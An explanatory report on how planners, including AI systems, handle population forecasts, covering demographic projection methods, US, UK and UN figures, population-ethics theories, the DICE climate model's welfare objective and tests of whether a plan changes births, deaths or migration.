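# Population forecasts in AI planning: when the number of people is a given and when it is a result of the plan

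## Population forecasts and the value of population size

A population forecast is an estimate of how many people will live in a place in some future year, usually broken down by age and sex. Governments rely on these forecasts to budget for pensions, build schools and lay water mains, and an AI system drafting a city plan can start from the same published tables. Whether it is good or bad for there to be more people is a separate question, which philosophers study in population ethics. A population axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better when they differ in how many people live or who those people are.

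A planner, in this report, is anything that compares courses of action and recommends or carries out one, whether it is a person, a model, an AI agent or an assistant. A planner might have to size schools, clinics and water supply for a region in 2056. Demographers have good tools for forecasting how many people will live there, which is a question of fact, but population data can't settle how many people it would be good for there to be, which is a question of value. At first sight, this planner needs only the forecast. An engineer who designs a reservoir for 1.2 million people has not endorsed 1.2 million as the right number.

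### How demographers build a projection

A projection is a calculation of future population from stated assumptions about births, deaths and migration. Every projection rests on a piece of bookkeeping, the population balance equation:

$$P_{t+1} = P_t + B_t - D_t + I_t - E_t$$

Here $P_t$ is the population at the start of year $t$, and the other letters stand for the births, deaths, immigrants and emigrants of that year. Suppose the region starts with 1,000,000 people, and in one year 10,000 are born, 9,000 die, 12,000 move in and 8,000 move out. The next year starts with 1,005,000. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget estimates for the US Congress, describes the same procedure in words in *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) and repeats it year by year until 2056.

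Births and deaths depend on people's ages, so demographers forecast population by age group. Next year's 41-year-olds are this year's 40-year-olds, minus those who die, plus or minus net migration. To forecast births, demographers multiply the number of women at each childbearing age by an assumed birth rate for that age and add up the results. The infants form the youngest age group, and the calculation repeats for each following year.

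Population forecasts depend on assumptions about fertility, mortality and migration. The Congressional Budget Office expects the total fertility rate to fall from 1.58 in 2026 to 1.53 in 2036 and then stay about there. This rate is the number of children an average woman would have if the birth rates of a given year held throughout her life. A generation needs a rate of 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. The agency also expects life expectancy at birth to rise from 79.0 to 82.3 years over the forecast's three decades, and net immigration (arrivals minus departures) to average 1.2 million a year from 2037 on.

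The planner's forecast is much firmer for the clinics than for the schools. *Some Snapshots of the US Demographic Future* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, points out that every native-born American who will be 25 or older in 2050 is already alive. Nearly all the elderly patients of 2056 are likewise alive now and can be counted, but the pupils have not been born, and many of their future mothers are still children. The number of pupils depends on an assumption about fertility, and official bodies disagree about it. The trustees of Social Security, the US public pension system, assume the total fertility rate will rise to 1.90 by 2045, about a quarter above the Congressional Budget Office's figure.

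In the agency's calculation, the US population grows for most of the next thirty years, but the number of people aged 24 or younger falls every year. A planner who added schools in proportion to the total population would therefore build too many.

### When a projection becomes a forecast

A forecast is a projection that someone claims will probably come true. The arithmetic can be the same whether or not anyone makes that claim. For example, the US Census Bureau publishes a main series, one with net immigration about 50 percent higher, and one with it about 50 percent lower. All three are projections, but they cannot all be forecasts because at most one can come true.

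British statisticians distinguish projections from forecasts. The Office for National Statistics states that its UK population projections are not forecasts and do not directly account for recent or future policy changes. The Department for Communities and Local Government explained in its *2012-based Household Projections* (2015) that the figures show how many households England would have if past trends in population and household formation continued, and do not attempt to predict what future governments might do.

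The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, sees no real difference between a projection and a forecast, partly because the two words have much the same etymology. Etymology is a poor guide to technical vocabulary, and the Census Bureau's rival series show that the distinction is real. But the complaint is partly right about how people use the figures, since a council that uses a projection to decide how many homes to build is treating it as a forecast. The 2015 release that said its figures were not forecasts also listed uses for them, including assessing how much housing England would need and supplying evidence for local authorities' plans.

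The United Nations goes further than its British colleagues and attaches probabilities. UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80 per cent probability that world population will peak within this century, against around 30 per cent a decade earlier. The central figures, in the press release that appeared as Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024), are 8.2 billion people in 2024, about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and about 10.2 billion in 2100. That last number is 700 million lower than the UN expected ten years before. (For the world as a whole the two migration terms cancel out, so only fertility and mortality can move it.)

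These remain the latest UN figures. In October 2026 the UN Population Division still presented the 2024 edition, its twenty-eighth, as its flagship report. [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, a newsletter on UN affairs, reports that budget cuts have pushed the next edition into 2027. It also reports that in 1984, when fewer than 5 billion people were alive, the UN projected the date when world population would reach 8 billion and was right to within a few months. One accurate projection does not prove that the method is reliable, but it suggests that the UN figures are a reasonable choice for a planner who needs a world total.

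### The policies already inside the number

National forecasts depend more on policy, because governments decide who may enter and who must leave. The Congressional Budget Office projects that the US population will grow from 349 million in 2026 to 364 million in 2056, based on the laws and policies in place on 30 September 2025. These figures cover the "Social Security area" population, which includes residents of the states and territories and some Americans abroad. In this projection, deaths exceed births from 2030, so all later growth comes from immigration, and growth stops by 2056.

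The agency aims for immigration figures in the middle of the likely range if no new legislation, administrative action or court decision intervenes. Its forecast of 364 million is therefore conditional. Such a figure is usually called a baseline population, meaning the population to expect if a stated default course is followed. The agency offers it as a benchmark for measuring how new laws would change the size of the population, which assumes that laws can change it.

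Three editions of the Congressional Budget Office's projections, published within thirteen months, give a rough idea of how much policies matter in practice. In January 2025, the Congressional Budget Office (2025) projected a population of 372 million for 2055. *An Update to the Demographic Outlook, 2025 to 2055*, published that September and based on policies as of 31 July, lowered the figure to 367 million. The January 2026 edition lowered it again to 364 million, about 8 million people, or 2.1 percent, below the January 2025 projection.

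Policy explains only part of the reduction, and the Congressional Budget Office gives no single total for that part. The effect of policy is clearest in 2025 and 2026. The agency cut its figure for net immigration from 2.0 million to 410,000 for 2025, and from 1.6 million to 570,000 for 2026. It attributes these cuts mainly to administrative actions since 20 January 2025, and to a lesser extent to the enforcement provisions of that year's reconciliation act. The two cuts together amount to about 2.6 million fewer people, equal to about a third of the eventual 8 million. The act's own share is small, at about 320,000 people according to *Trump says he wants a ‘baby boom’* (Groves, 2025), an Associated Press report on the September edition.

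Later in the period, lower fertility accounts for most of the reduction, with an average of 200,000 fewer births a year from 2036 to 2055. Much of that decline reflects new birth data and a new method of projecting fertility rates for foreign-born women. Policy also contributes, because the agency now expects fewer foreign-born women, who have more children on average. The revision between September and January, however, had little to do with policy. New records showed that the population in 2021 had been smaller than the agency thought, and the agency lowered its projected fertility rates again.

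Brookings' *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows, 2025–2028* (2026), a December update, reports that US net migration was negative in 2025 and will likely stay negative in 2026. IBTimes UK's *US Population Projected to Shrink for First Time Since 1790* (2026) gives details of Brookings' joint analysis with the American Enterprise Institute, which projects about 500,000 more births than deaths in 2026 and a net migration loss of between 340,000 and 890,000. Together, these figures imply a population change between a gain of 160,000 and a loss of 390,000. With the January figure of 570,000 net arrivals, the population would instead grow by more than a million.

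The researchers attribute the width of the range to poor data on arrivals and departures. They attribute the steep fall mostly to fewer arrivals, and judge that decisions about legal admissions matter at least as much as enforcement. Refugee admissions, for example, fell from 105,000 in 2024 to 11,500 in 2025. A planner who takes the figure of 364 million from a table is therefore also accepting its assumptions about border policy, which may be outdated.

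Forecasts of nearly the same population can also differ widely. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056 (May 2026)* (2026) projects 343.5 million residents in 2026 and 371.5 million in 2056. It starts lower than the Congressional Budget Office's forecast because it counts a narrower population, but it projects an increase of 28 million people, compared with the Congressional Budget Office's 15 million.

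A disclaimer about policy does not stop a population projection from reflecting policy. The Office for National Statistics bases its migration assumption on observed trends, which depend in part on which visas past governments chose to grant. In its latest projections, it lowered the long-term figure from 340,000 to 230,000 a year. Over thirty years, that reduction amounts to 3.3 million fewer people, not counting their children.

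### How many people it would be good for there to be

None of this bears on the second question, which philosophers discuss using the idea of lifetime welfare, a number for how well a person's whole life goes, with zero for a life of neutral value. Suppose the region could end up with either 1.0 million people, each with a lifetime welfare of 50 (Small), or 1.2 million, each with 45 (Large). The figures are invented, and nobody can measure welfare this precisely, but they are enough to show where the four main views disagree.

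- On the total view, an outcome is better the larger its sum of lifetime welfare. Large comes to 54 million and Small to 50 million, so Large is better.
- On the average view, an outcome is better the higher its lifetime welfare per person. Small is better, by 50 to 45.
- On the critical-level view, each life adds its lifetime welfare minus a fixed threshold, the critical level. With a threshold of 10, Large wins by 42 million to 40 million; with a threshold of 30, Small wins by 20 million to 18 million.
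- On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only by being better or worse for someone. Suppose the million people of Small would also exist in Large, each of them worse off by 5, and the other 200,000 would otherwise never have been born. Large is worse for the million, and most who hold the view deny that never being born would have been worse for the rest, so Small is better.

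Better demographic forecasts would not settle this disagreement, because someone could be certain that Large was coming and still not know whether that would be good.

A forecast of how many people will live in a region does not settle whether a larger or smaller population would be better. Planners who overlook this often do no harm, because when every option leaves the number of people the same, the total, average and critical-level views all rank the options alike. This is usually the case when planning a reservoir, for example. But suppose the region's government also asks whether to subsidise childcare and open 60,000 building plots to newcomers. The planner finds a forecast of 1.15 million people for 2056 and uses that figure to estimate costs both with and without the scheme. If the scheme works, there will be more children and newcomers than the forecast allows for. The analysis leaves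 out both the cost of meeting their needs and the benefit of their lives, which in effect gives those lives a value of zero.

It is the same mistake to treat the forecast as a target. If the forecast is 1.15 million and the childcare scheme would bring the region to 1.2 million, a minister might object that this is 50,000 too many. That may be too many for the pipes if engineers have already laid them. But the forecast is only an estimate of the population without the scheme, and it gives no reason to prefer that number to a larger or smaller one.

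## What a fixed population settles and what it leaves open

Suppose the region will have 1,000,000 people whatever its government does. Economists call such a population exogenous, meaning that it is determined outside the plan. The government is choosing between two plans for roads and clinics. Plan P would give each person a lifetime welfare of 60, and plan Q would give each person 62.

Q is better on the total view, by 62 million to 60 million, and on the average view, by 62 to 60. On the critical-level view with a threshold of 10, Q is better by 52 million to 50 million. The agreement does not depend on these particular numbers. Write $N$ for the number of people, $A$ for their average lifetime welfare and $c$ for the critical level:

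$$\text{total} = NA, \qquad \text{critical-level score} = N(A-c) = NA - Nc$$

If $N$ is the same under every option, the total is the average multiplied by a constant, and the critical-level score is the total minus a constant, so all three measures rank the options in the same order. With a threshold of 70, for example, P would score −10 million and Q −8 million, and Q would still rank first.

So the planner can choose between P and Q without choosing among the three views. *The Sum of Averages* (Grill, 2023) makes the same point about total and average welfare, and credits Henry Sidgwick with noticing that earlier utilitarians had overlooked how our actions affect the number of people there will be. *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation* (Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears, 2022) adds that an objective counting only the welfare of those who exist in every outcome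 also agrees when the population is fixed. That requires the same people under every option, which is a stronger condition than the same number of people.

The agreement also leaves out fairness. Suppose a third plan gives half the people 30 and the other half 94. The average is again 62, so all three views rank this plan level with Q, although many people would think it much worse. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 paper, considers objectives that a very capable AI might maximise. Even with population size constant, an AI that maximises average welfare might aim only to raise total consumption, while one that follows the philosopher John Rawls would redistribute until everyone had the same.

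### The same number of different people

A forecast of one million people doesn't settle who those people will be. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, first asks whether exactly the same people would exist in both outcomes being compared, and if not, whether the same number would. A plan can easily change who is born without changing how many people there are. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, and if our parents had conceived a moment later, they would have had a different child. Kuruc and colleagues point out that a large fiscal stimulus that affects people's behaviour at all will change which children they conceive, and eventually the entire set of future citizens. A new road network would have the same effect.

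Even when the number of people is fixed, a plan can affect who exists, and this matters to some person-affecting views. Suppose 700,000 of the region's million people will exist under either plan, and the other 300,000 will be different people depending on which plan the government picks. P gives everyone 60, as before. A revised Q gives 59 to the 700,000 and 69 to its own 300,000. The average under Q is still 62, so the total, average and critical-level views still prefer it. A narrow person-affecting view favours P, because P is better for each of the 700,000 and, on that view, worse for nobody, since the 300,000 who would do well under Q would never exist under P.

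The narrow view has an awkward consequence for plans with distant effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that a responsible environmental policy very probably makes no particular future person better off, because it brings different, better-off people into existence. If the people who exist because of a reckless policy have lives worth living, the policy seems to have harmed none of them. Parfit rejects narrow principles for this reason and favours wide ones, which count coming into existence with a good life as a benefit. A wide principle can count the good lives of Q's 300,000 people in favour of Q.

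For a plan that mostly affects people already alive, the narrow and wide principles will rarely lead to different conclusions. They do so more often as the plan's horizon lengthens, but a population table doesn't show this because the totals are identical.

### Whose welfare counts

Every population figure also depends on who is counted. Suppose the original plan Q, which gives each of the region's million residents 2 units more than P, would take water from a river, and 500,000 people downstream would each lose 5 units. The residents would gain 2 million units and the people downstream would lose 2.5 million. All three views choose Q if the planner counts only residents, and P if the planner counts everyone affected. Since the views agree in both cases, the choice depends only on who has standing, meaning whose welfare the evaluation counts.

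Demographers draw population boundaries for purposes other than deciding whose welfare counts. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, counts the population of the Social Security area, which has no bearing on whose welfare a reservoir should serve. Population tables also exclude animals, although utilitarians often count animals' happiness. Hurka acknowledges this in *Average Utilitarianisms* (1982) but sets animals aside for simplicity.

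### When one generation is larger than another

A forecast can also treat a population as given when its size changes over time. Suppose a region has 1 million people now and will have 2 million later, whatever it does, and that each person lives in only one of the two periods. The region can afford either clinics, which would give 3 units of welfare to each person living now, or a sea wall, which would give 2 units to each person living later.

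| Gain in welfare | Clinics | Sea wall |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3 million | 4 million |
| Sum of the two periods' averages | 3 | 2 |
| One average over all 3 million people | 1 | 1.33 |

Total welfare is higher with the sea wall, but the sum of the averages is higher with the clinics. The two measures disagree because the second divides each period's welfare by that period's own population. An extra unit of welfare for one person raises the first period's average by one millionth of a unit and the second period's by one two-millionth, so each person in the larger generation counts half as much. The disagreement does not depend on whether more people would be better, since nobody's existence is at stake.

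A single average over everyone who ever lives avoids this, because it divides by the same 3 million whichever project the region chooses. With $n_t$ people in period $t$ and average welfare $a_t$, the three measures are:

$$\sum_t n_t a_t, \qquad \sum_t a_t, \qquad \frac{\sum_t n_t a_t}{\sum_t n_t}$$

The first and last differ only by a constant when a forecast fixes every $n_t$. Hurka distinguishes six theories that could all be called "average utilitarianism", depending on whether they sum or average across people and across times, and in which order. The order does not affect the total.

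Grill defends a sum of averages, which takes the average lifetime welfare of the people born in each year and adds those averages together. Its main attraction is that a child's welfare is compared only with that of others born at about the same time. If we instead take a single average over everyone who ever lives, then, oddly, whether it is good to have a child today depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, since even a happy child could pull the average down. Summing the averages also gives value to the population's continued existence, because each further year adds another average.

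Neither advantage helps a planner whose population is fixed. The ancient Egyptians add the same amount to the single average under every option, so they don't affect which option ranks first, and no option shortens or extends the population's future. Members of large generations still get less weight. Grill is willing to accept this for future people. If the population of 2207 turned out to be twice what we expected, a benefit to someone born that year could be worth half what we had thought. Grill finds the same conclusion implausible for people who already exist.

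Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, offer a more damaging objection. Two people are born in the first period, with lifetime welfare of 21 and 31, and one in the second, with 11. The averages are 26 and 11, so the score, which is their sum, is 37. If the person with 21 is born in the second period instead, and all three people end up one unit worse off, the averages become 30 and 15. The score rises to 45, even though the same three people exist and each is worse off.

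That example changes the number of births in each period, but the same problem can arise when the forecast is fully fixed. Suppose one person has a welfare of 10 in the first period and two people have 20 each in the second, so the averages sum to 30. If the person at 10 changes places with one of the others and everyone then loses one unit, the averages become 19 and 14. Their sum rises to 33, although total welfare falls from 50 to 47. A planner with a fixed population therefore has little reason to add up separate averages and good reason not to.

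Uncertainty can bring the disagreement back, even for the single average. Suppose the region is equally likely to have 1 million or 2 million people, and the government's choice cannot affect which. Small pipes would give each person 3 units if the population is 1 million and nothing if it is 2 million. Large pipes would give each person 2 units if the population is 2 million and nothing if it is 1 million. The expected total is higher with the large pipes (2 million units against 1.5 million), but the expected average is higher with the small ones (1.5 units against 1). The three views are certain to agree only when the population is the same under every option and known in advance.

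### The objective in a climate model

The weight given to large generations matters in practice because economists have built it into the models that they use to recommend carbon prices. The best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which William Nordhaus began developing around 1990. It weighs the cost of cutting emissions now against the damage that warming would do later, and finds the path of emission cuts with the highest score. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, set out the score for the 2023 version:

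$$W = \sum_t L(t)\,\frac{c(t)^{1-\varphi}}{1-\varphi}\,(1+\rho)^{-t}$$

Here $L(t)$ is world population and $c(t)$ is consumption per person, which includes things like health and leisure as well as purchases. The fraction converts consumption into welfare, and $\varphi$ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With $\varphi$ set at 1.5, someone who consumes four times as much as another person gains an eighth as much from an extra dollar. The last term discounts future welfare at a rate $\rho$ of 1 percent a year, so welfare a century from now counts about 37 percent as much as welfare today.

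DICE multiplies each period's welfare by its population, so it follows a discounted version of the total view. The population itself comes from a separate equation, which moves forward five years at a time from 7,753 million people in 2020:

$$L(t+1) = L(t)\left[\frac{10{,}825}{L(t)}\right]^{0.145}$$

In DICE, world population rises towards a limit of about 10.8 billion, which Barrage and Nordhaus take from UN projections. The population equation does not include temperature, income or the carbon price, so every climate policy that DICE compares has the same number of people in each year.

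This makes the formula unsuitable for judging population size. When $\varphi$ is 1.5, each person's welfare is $-2/\sqrt{c}$, which is negative at any level of consumption $c$. Taken literally as a view about population, the formula would count every additional person as a loss, however rich. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025), which uses RICE, the regional version of DICE, adds 1 to the same expression so that sufficiently well-off people have positive welfare. The added 1 doesn't affect the choice of climate policy, because the population is the same under every policy and so every policy's score rises by the same amount.

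### Carbon prices with the population given

In *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017) tested how much the treatment of population matters in DICE. They used the 2013 version nearly unchanged, except that they fixed the savings rate at 25.8 percent, which made little difference to the results. They ran it with four population paths. Three were the UN's low, medium and high projections from 2015, which differ by half a child per woman and which the researchers extended beyond 2100. The fourth, an "ultralow" path, assumed that fertility would settle at 1.5 children per woman.

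For each path, the model searched for the best carbon prices twice. One search maximised DICE's own objective, discounted total welfare. The other removed population from the objective and maximised the discounted sum of each period's average welfare. In both searches, carbon prices did not affect population.

Under the total, the best carbon price for 2025 was more than 85 percent higher with the UN's high population projection than with its low one, compared with only 5 percent higher under the sum of averages. By 2050 the gap under the total had grown to 120 percent. It was also best under the total to eliminate emissions more than half a century sooner on the high path than on the low one, and it never became worthwhile to eliminate them completely on the ultralow path. A larger population led to less warming under the best policy, because emissions fell faster.

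A larger future population affects the best carbon price in two ways. More people produce more emissions, which matters under either objective. If the objective is total welfare, preventing a given amount of warming is also worth more because it protects more people. To separate the two effects, Scovronick and colleagues ran the model with one population path driving the economy and another weighting people's welfare. In the early decades, the best carbon price followed the path used for the weights. The path driving the economy mattered more only after about a century.

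When the objective is total welfare, population growth works like a lower discount rate. The researchers found that switching from the UN's low population path to its high one changed climate policy about as much as cutting the rate of pure time preference ($\rho$ in the formula) from 1.5 percent to 0.1 percent. Economists have argued about that rate for decades, but few had examined how the models value population.

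With the population given, the difference between total and average welfare in these results comes from using a separate average for each period. Scovronick and colleagues considered dividing the discounted total by the discounted number of people across all generations, but left this version out because it would have given the same results as the total. The choice of critical level would not have changed the best carbon price either. These results therefore do not by themselves show that climate policy depends on whether we value total or average welfare, although the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, quoted in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2021), says that this choice will make a great difference to the conclusions.

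So the gap between 85 percent and 5 percent mostly reflects whether a planner gives more weight to periods with more people. A planner who maximises the total still has a strong reason to find out which UN projection is most accurate before setting a carbon price for 2025, while one who adds up averages has hardly any reason to.

Modellers who fix the population still have to choose other weights. RICE divides the world into 12 regions and takes each region's population as given. Its standard objective multiplies each region's welfare by a Negishi weight (*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*). Modellers introduced these weights to limit redistribution between regions, and Scovronick and colleagues dropped them when they checked their results in RICE. Equity weights instead count a dollar of damage for more when a poorer person bears it. *Normative aspects in modeling the urgency of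 climate policy* (Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters, 2026) reviewed 515 studies that estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage, in today's money, from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Fewer than 5 percent of those published between 2020 and 2025 used equity weights.

For the social cost of carbon, the same review cites average estimates of $80 a tonne among studies that use a 3 percent discount rate and $308 among those that use 1.5 percent. The US government has responded to such disputes by setting the measure aside. *How Should We Value the Future?* (Kemp and Van Doren, 2025) reports that an executive order issued at the start of President Trump's second term told federal agencies to stop considering it when they assess regulations. An agency that stops considering it still has to decide how strict its rules should be, and so how much future damage matters.

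### What happens when the model compares populations

Scovronick and colleagues also used their model to compare the population paths, each under its own best climate policy. The table gives the scores as percentages of the score for the UN's medium path. The dollar amounts are critical levels, in yearly income per person.

| Objective | High path | Medium path | Low path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of averages | 99.5 | 100 | 100.6 |
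| Total, critical level $3,775 | 192.3 | 100 | 40.4 |
| Total, critical level $0 | 133.6 | 100 | 77.7 |

The sum of averages is slightly higher with fewer people, and the total is much higher with more. The critical level, which had no effect on the carbon price, now changes the scores a great deal. DICE's default level, $3,775, follows from a constant in its welfare formula, much like the 1 in RICE. At a critical level of about $43,900, roughly income per person in Britain at the time, the high and low paths would score the same.

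The researchers point out a tension in earlier work on climate policy. Many authors had recommended slower population growth to limit warming, yet every leading model with an explicit objective used total welfare. In DICE, that objective counts having fewer people as far worse than the warming they would cause. Total welfare could still favour a smaller population, but only if it brought large enough benefits that DICE leaves out.

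Lee Wexler had seen the problem two decades earlier. *Improving Population Assumptions in Greenhouse Gas Emissions Models* (Wexler 1996) surveyed nine models and sets of scenarios, from detailed models of energy use to an early version of DICE. All of them took population as a fixed input, most often from World Bank projections. Modellers seemed to think the effects of the economy and the environment on births, deaths and migration were too uncertain to include. A few researchers have since built climate models in which population responds.

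Wexler knew that the population figures fed into the models from outside could greatly affect their results. In a test Nordhaus published in 1994, a high population path roughly doubled the optimal rate of emission cuts in DICE and nearly tripled the optimal carbon tax. Some economists were also proposing family planning and girls' education as ways to reduce emissions, and Wexler asked why the models did not treat population as something policy could change.

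The obstacle was the objective, a population-weighted total that Wexler called "Benthamite", after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. With a fixed population it seems fair, because it gives each person's welfare the same weight however large their generation is. If policy can change the population, the same formula values population growth for its own sake, which Wexler expected many people to find inappropriate. More exactly, it favours adding people whenever it gives them positive welfare. The modeller may have chosen the weights only to treat existing generations equally, but would now be using them to decide how many people there should be.

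Removing the weights creates the opposite problem, because the sum of averages discounts the welfare of people in large generations. Wexler suggested a two-step compromise. The model would first find the best policy for each population path using an objective that treats generations fairly, then compare the outcomes using the sum of averages, which places no value on population growth in itself. This would stop the model from neglecting people merely because they belong to a large generation. But the second step is still not neutral about population size. It gives no credit for additional good lives, so someone who holds the total view would reject it.

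## Checking whether a plan changes births, deaths or migration

The climate-economy model DICE uses the same world population forecast for every carbon price, which is right only if carbon prices don't affect births or deaths. More generally, a planner can treat a quantity as given only if none of the available options changes it. Economists call a population endogenous when it depends on what the planner chooses.

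### States of the world and consequences of acts

The test uses the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 distinction between states of the world and consequences. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, by Heckerman and Shachter, repeats his example of someone making an omelette with five good eggs already in the bowl and a sixth that may be bad. Whether the sixth egg is bad is a state of the world, because nothing the cook does can change it. The number of eggs in the omelette is a consequence, because it depends on both the egg and whether the cook breaks it into the bowl. For a planner deciding on a childcare subsidy, the size of the next generation is a consequence, even if a published table makes it look like a state.

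The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who treats passing as a given when it may depend on studying. The student decides not to study, reasoning that the effort is wasted whether they are going to pass or fail. Suppose that passing is worth 100 and the effort of studying subtracts 10. If we hold the result fixed, not studying is better by 10 in either case. But if studying raises the chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.9, its expected value is 80, against 50 for not studying. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the student's table of outcomes would be adequate only if they were sure that studying had no effect on the chance of passing.

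A minister could use the same bad argument to reject the childcare subsidy. If the region will have 1.2 million people in 2056, the minister might say, it doesn't need the subsidy, and if it will have 1.15 million, the subsidy will have failed, so the money is wasted either way.

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which the textbook chapter *Decision Theory* presents as an improvement on Savage's, handles such cases by letting the probability of a state depend on the act. This corrects the student's mistake but allows another, because an act and a state can be correlated without either causing the other. For example, councils may approve more homes where they expect growth. A planner who only compared places with many approvals to places with few would then conclude that the new homes had attracted people who were coming anyway.

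Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's version, the expected utility of an act $A$ is

$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(K_i)\sum_j P(C_j \mid K_i \,\&\, A)\;U(C_j \,\&\, K_i \,\&\, A)$$

Each $K_i$ is a full description of the things the planner cannot influence, each $C_j$ describes things it may influence, and $U$ is the value of the outcome. The number of 40-year-olds alive today belongs in $K$, while the number of births in the 2040s belongs in $C$ if any option affects it.

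Heckerman and Shachter offer a precise way to sort the two. They call a quantity unresponsive to a decision if, in every state the planner thinks possible, it would have the same value whichever option the planner chose. For population $N$, state $s$ and any two options $a$ and $b$:

$$N(s,a) = N(s,b)$$

Planners can treat a population as a given even when its size is very uncertain, as long as the plan doesn't affect it. For example, the region might have 1 million people or 2 million, but its population is still a given if the choice of water pipes doesn't change it.

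A plan can change the population even if the central forecast is the same with and without it. Suppose a new port would bring in 20,000 people if trade grows and drive away 20,000 if trade collapses, and the two are equally likely. The port doesn't change the central forecast, but the population still depends on whether the region builds it.

Heckerman and Shachter argue that what causes what can also depend on which decisions are available. For example, a county council can take visa rules as given, but a national government can't if it is revising them. A planner that gains new powers therefore has to repeat the test.

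### One forecast for each option

Decision analysts draw diagrams with arrows from decisions to the things they affect. For a population, the planner draws an arrow from each option to fertility, mortality or migration wherever the option could change it. The childcare subsidy gets an arrow to fertility, and the 60,000 building plots get one to migration. New clinics get an arrow to mortality, and perhaps another to migration if people move to be near them. The arrows can also form chains, since newcomers have children. By leaving out an arrow, the planner claims that the option has no effect there, and should be able to defend that claim.

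The planner then runs the population balance equation once for each option, including doing nothing. This produces a policy-conditional forecast, meaning a separate population forecast for each option. Every run should start from the same current population and use the same assumptions about anything the options don't affect. Otherwise a difference between two runs might come from a change of data source rather than the plans.

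*The impact of family planning on maternal mortality in Indonesia* compares about 233 million births between 1970 and 2017 with a simulated 383 million if the country had had no family planning programme. The programme averted 13 percent of the simulated births in 1970–1984 and 54 percent in 2015–2017. Using the same birth total for both cases would have hidden part of the benefit, because the programme prevented some maternal deaths by reducing the number of births. The gap of 150 million depends heavily on the assumption that contraception accounted for 80 percent of the change in fertility.

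### Effects on deaths, births and moves

A plan can affect both deaths and births at once even if nobody thinks of it as population policy. Between 2015 and 2017, the charity GiveDirectly gave $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households in Kenya, in a randomised trial covering 653 villages. Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* that the money reduced deaths before the age of one by 48 percent and deaths before five by 45 percent. Women worked about half as many hours around childbirth, and hospital deliveries rose by 45 percent. The effect faded quickly when the cash arrived more than three months from the birth, so the same budget could change mortality a lot or hardly at all, depending on when households receive the money.

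The transfers also raised the share of women giving birth by 10 percent, but only temporarily, and the number of children women had over their lifetimes did not change. In the short run, there would have been about 100 extra births per thousand births, compared with 19 infants saved. In the long run, only the saved children add to the population.

Childcare and housing subsidies may change when parents have children or how many they have. If a subsidy leads parents to have a child two years earlier than they had planned, the region needs school places sooner, but its population in 2056 will be much the same. If they have a child they would otherwise not have had, the population grows, and that child may later have children too. The planner cannot tell which has happened from a rise in births soon after the subsidy begins.

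Migration can change a population quickly. Four of the six countries whose populations grew fastest in the 2000s were Gulf states, including Qatar and Kuwait, and most of their growth came from immigration (Roodman 2014, *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility*). Changes to border rules can affect migration within a year, as the fall in US refugee admissions in 2025 showed. Jobs and housing also affect a region's population, because people can move there from elsewhere in the country.

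When a plan attracts people, the planner should count as new residents only those who would not have lived in the region without it. Suppose the region's 60,000 plots would house 120,000 people, but 70 percent of them would have lived in the region anyway, in older or more crowded homes. The plots then add 36,000 people. A planner that assumed 120,000 new residents would build far too many schools, and one that assumed none would build too few.

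### When saved lives lead to fewer births

If a health programme prevents 1,000 deaths, the population need not end up 1,000 larger, because parents who lose fewer children may have fewer. Let $r$ be the number of births averted for each death averted. The programme then adds

$$1{,}000\,(1-r)$$

people. With $r$ at 0.4 it adds 600, and with $r$ at 1 it adds none. If $r$ is above 1, saving lives makes the population smaller.

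Parents may respond to child mortality because they want a certain number of surviving children. Some have another child after losing one, and others have extra children in advance because they expect to lose some. Breastfeeding also delays a woman's next pregnancy, so a mother whose baby dies is likely to conceive again sooner. But better health can also increase births, because healthier women are more likely to carry a pregnancy to term.

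GiveWell, which recommends charities, commissioned Roodman's review of the evidence to find out how saving lives affects population growth. The estimates in the review vary greatly.

| Evidence reviewed by Roodman | $r$ | People added per 1,000 deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons across developing countries | 2 to 5 | −4,000 to −1,000 |
| 20 mostly wealthy countries, 1900–2000 | 0.8 | 200 |
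| Families in Uttar Pradesh, India, 1963–1999 | 0.37 to 0.52 | 480 to 630 |
| US states after the first antibiotics, 1930–1970 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Families in northern Ghana, 1993–2003 | 0 | 1,000 |

The cross-country figures are the least believable. An $r$ of 4 would mean that a family has four more children because one died. Causation probably also runs the other way, since a woman who has fewer children has fewer who can die. *Generating and capitalizing on the demographic dividend potential in sub-Saharan Africa* cites similar studies, in which fertility falls by 0.5 to 0.9 births per woman when child mortality falls by 50 per thousand. For a woman with six births, the lower mortality means 0.3 fewer child deaths, so these estimates imply an $r$ of about 1.7 to 3 and have the same problem.

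Data on individual families are useful but can mislead. A study in the Matlab district of Bangladesh followed 8,000 women from 1982 to 1993. When a newborn died, the mother's monthly chance of becoming pregnant again was about 60 times higher. When an older child died, it was 6.2 times higher, which suggests that much of the increase after a newborn's death came from the end of breastfeeding. But the chance was 9.7 times higher even among women who lost a child only after the next pregnancy. Those deaths could not have caused the earlier pregnancies, so something else, such as poverty, must have been raising both births and deaths.

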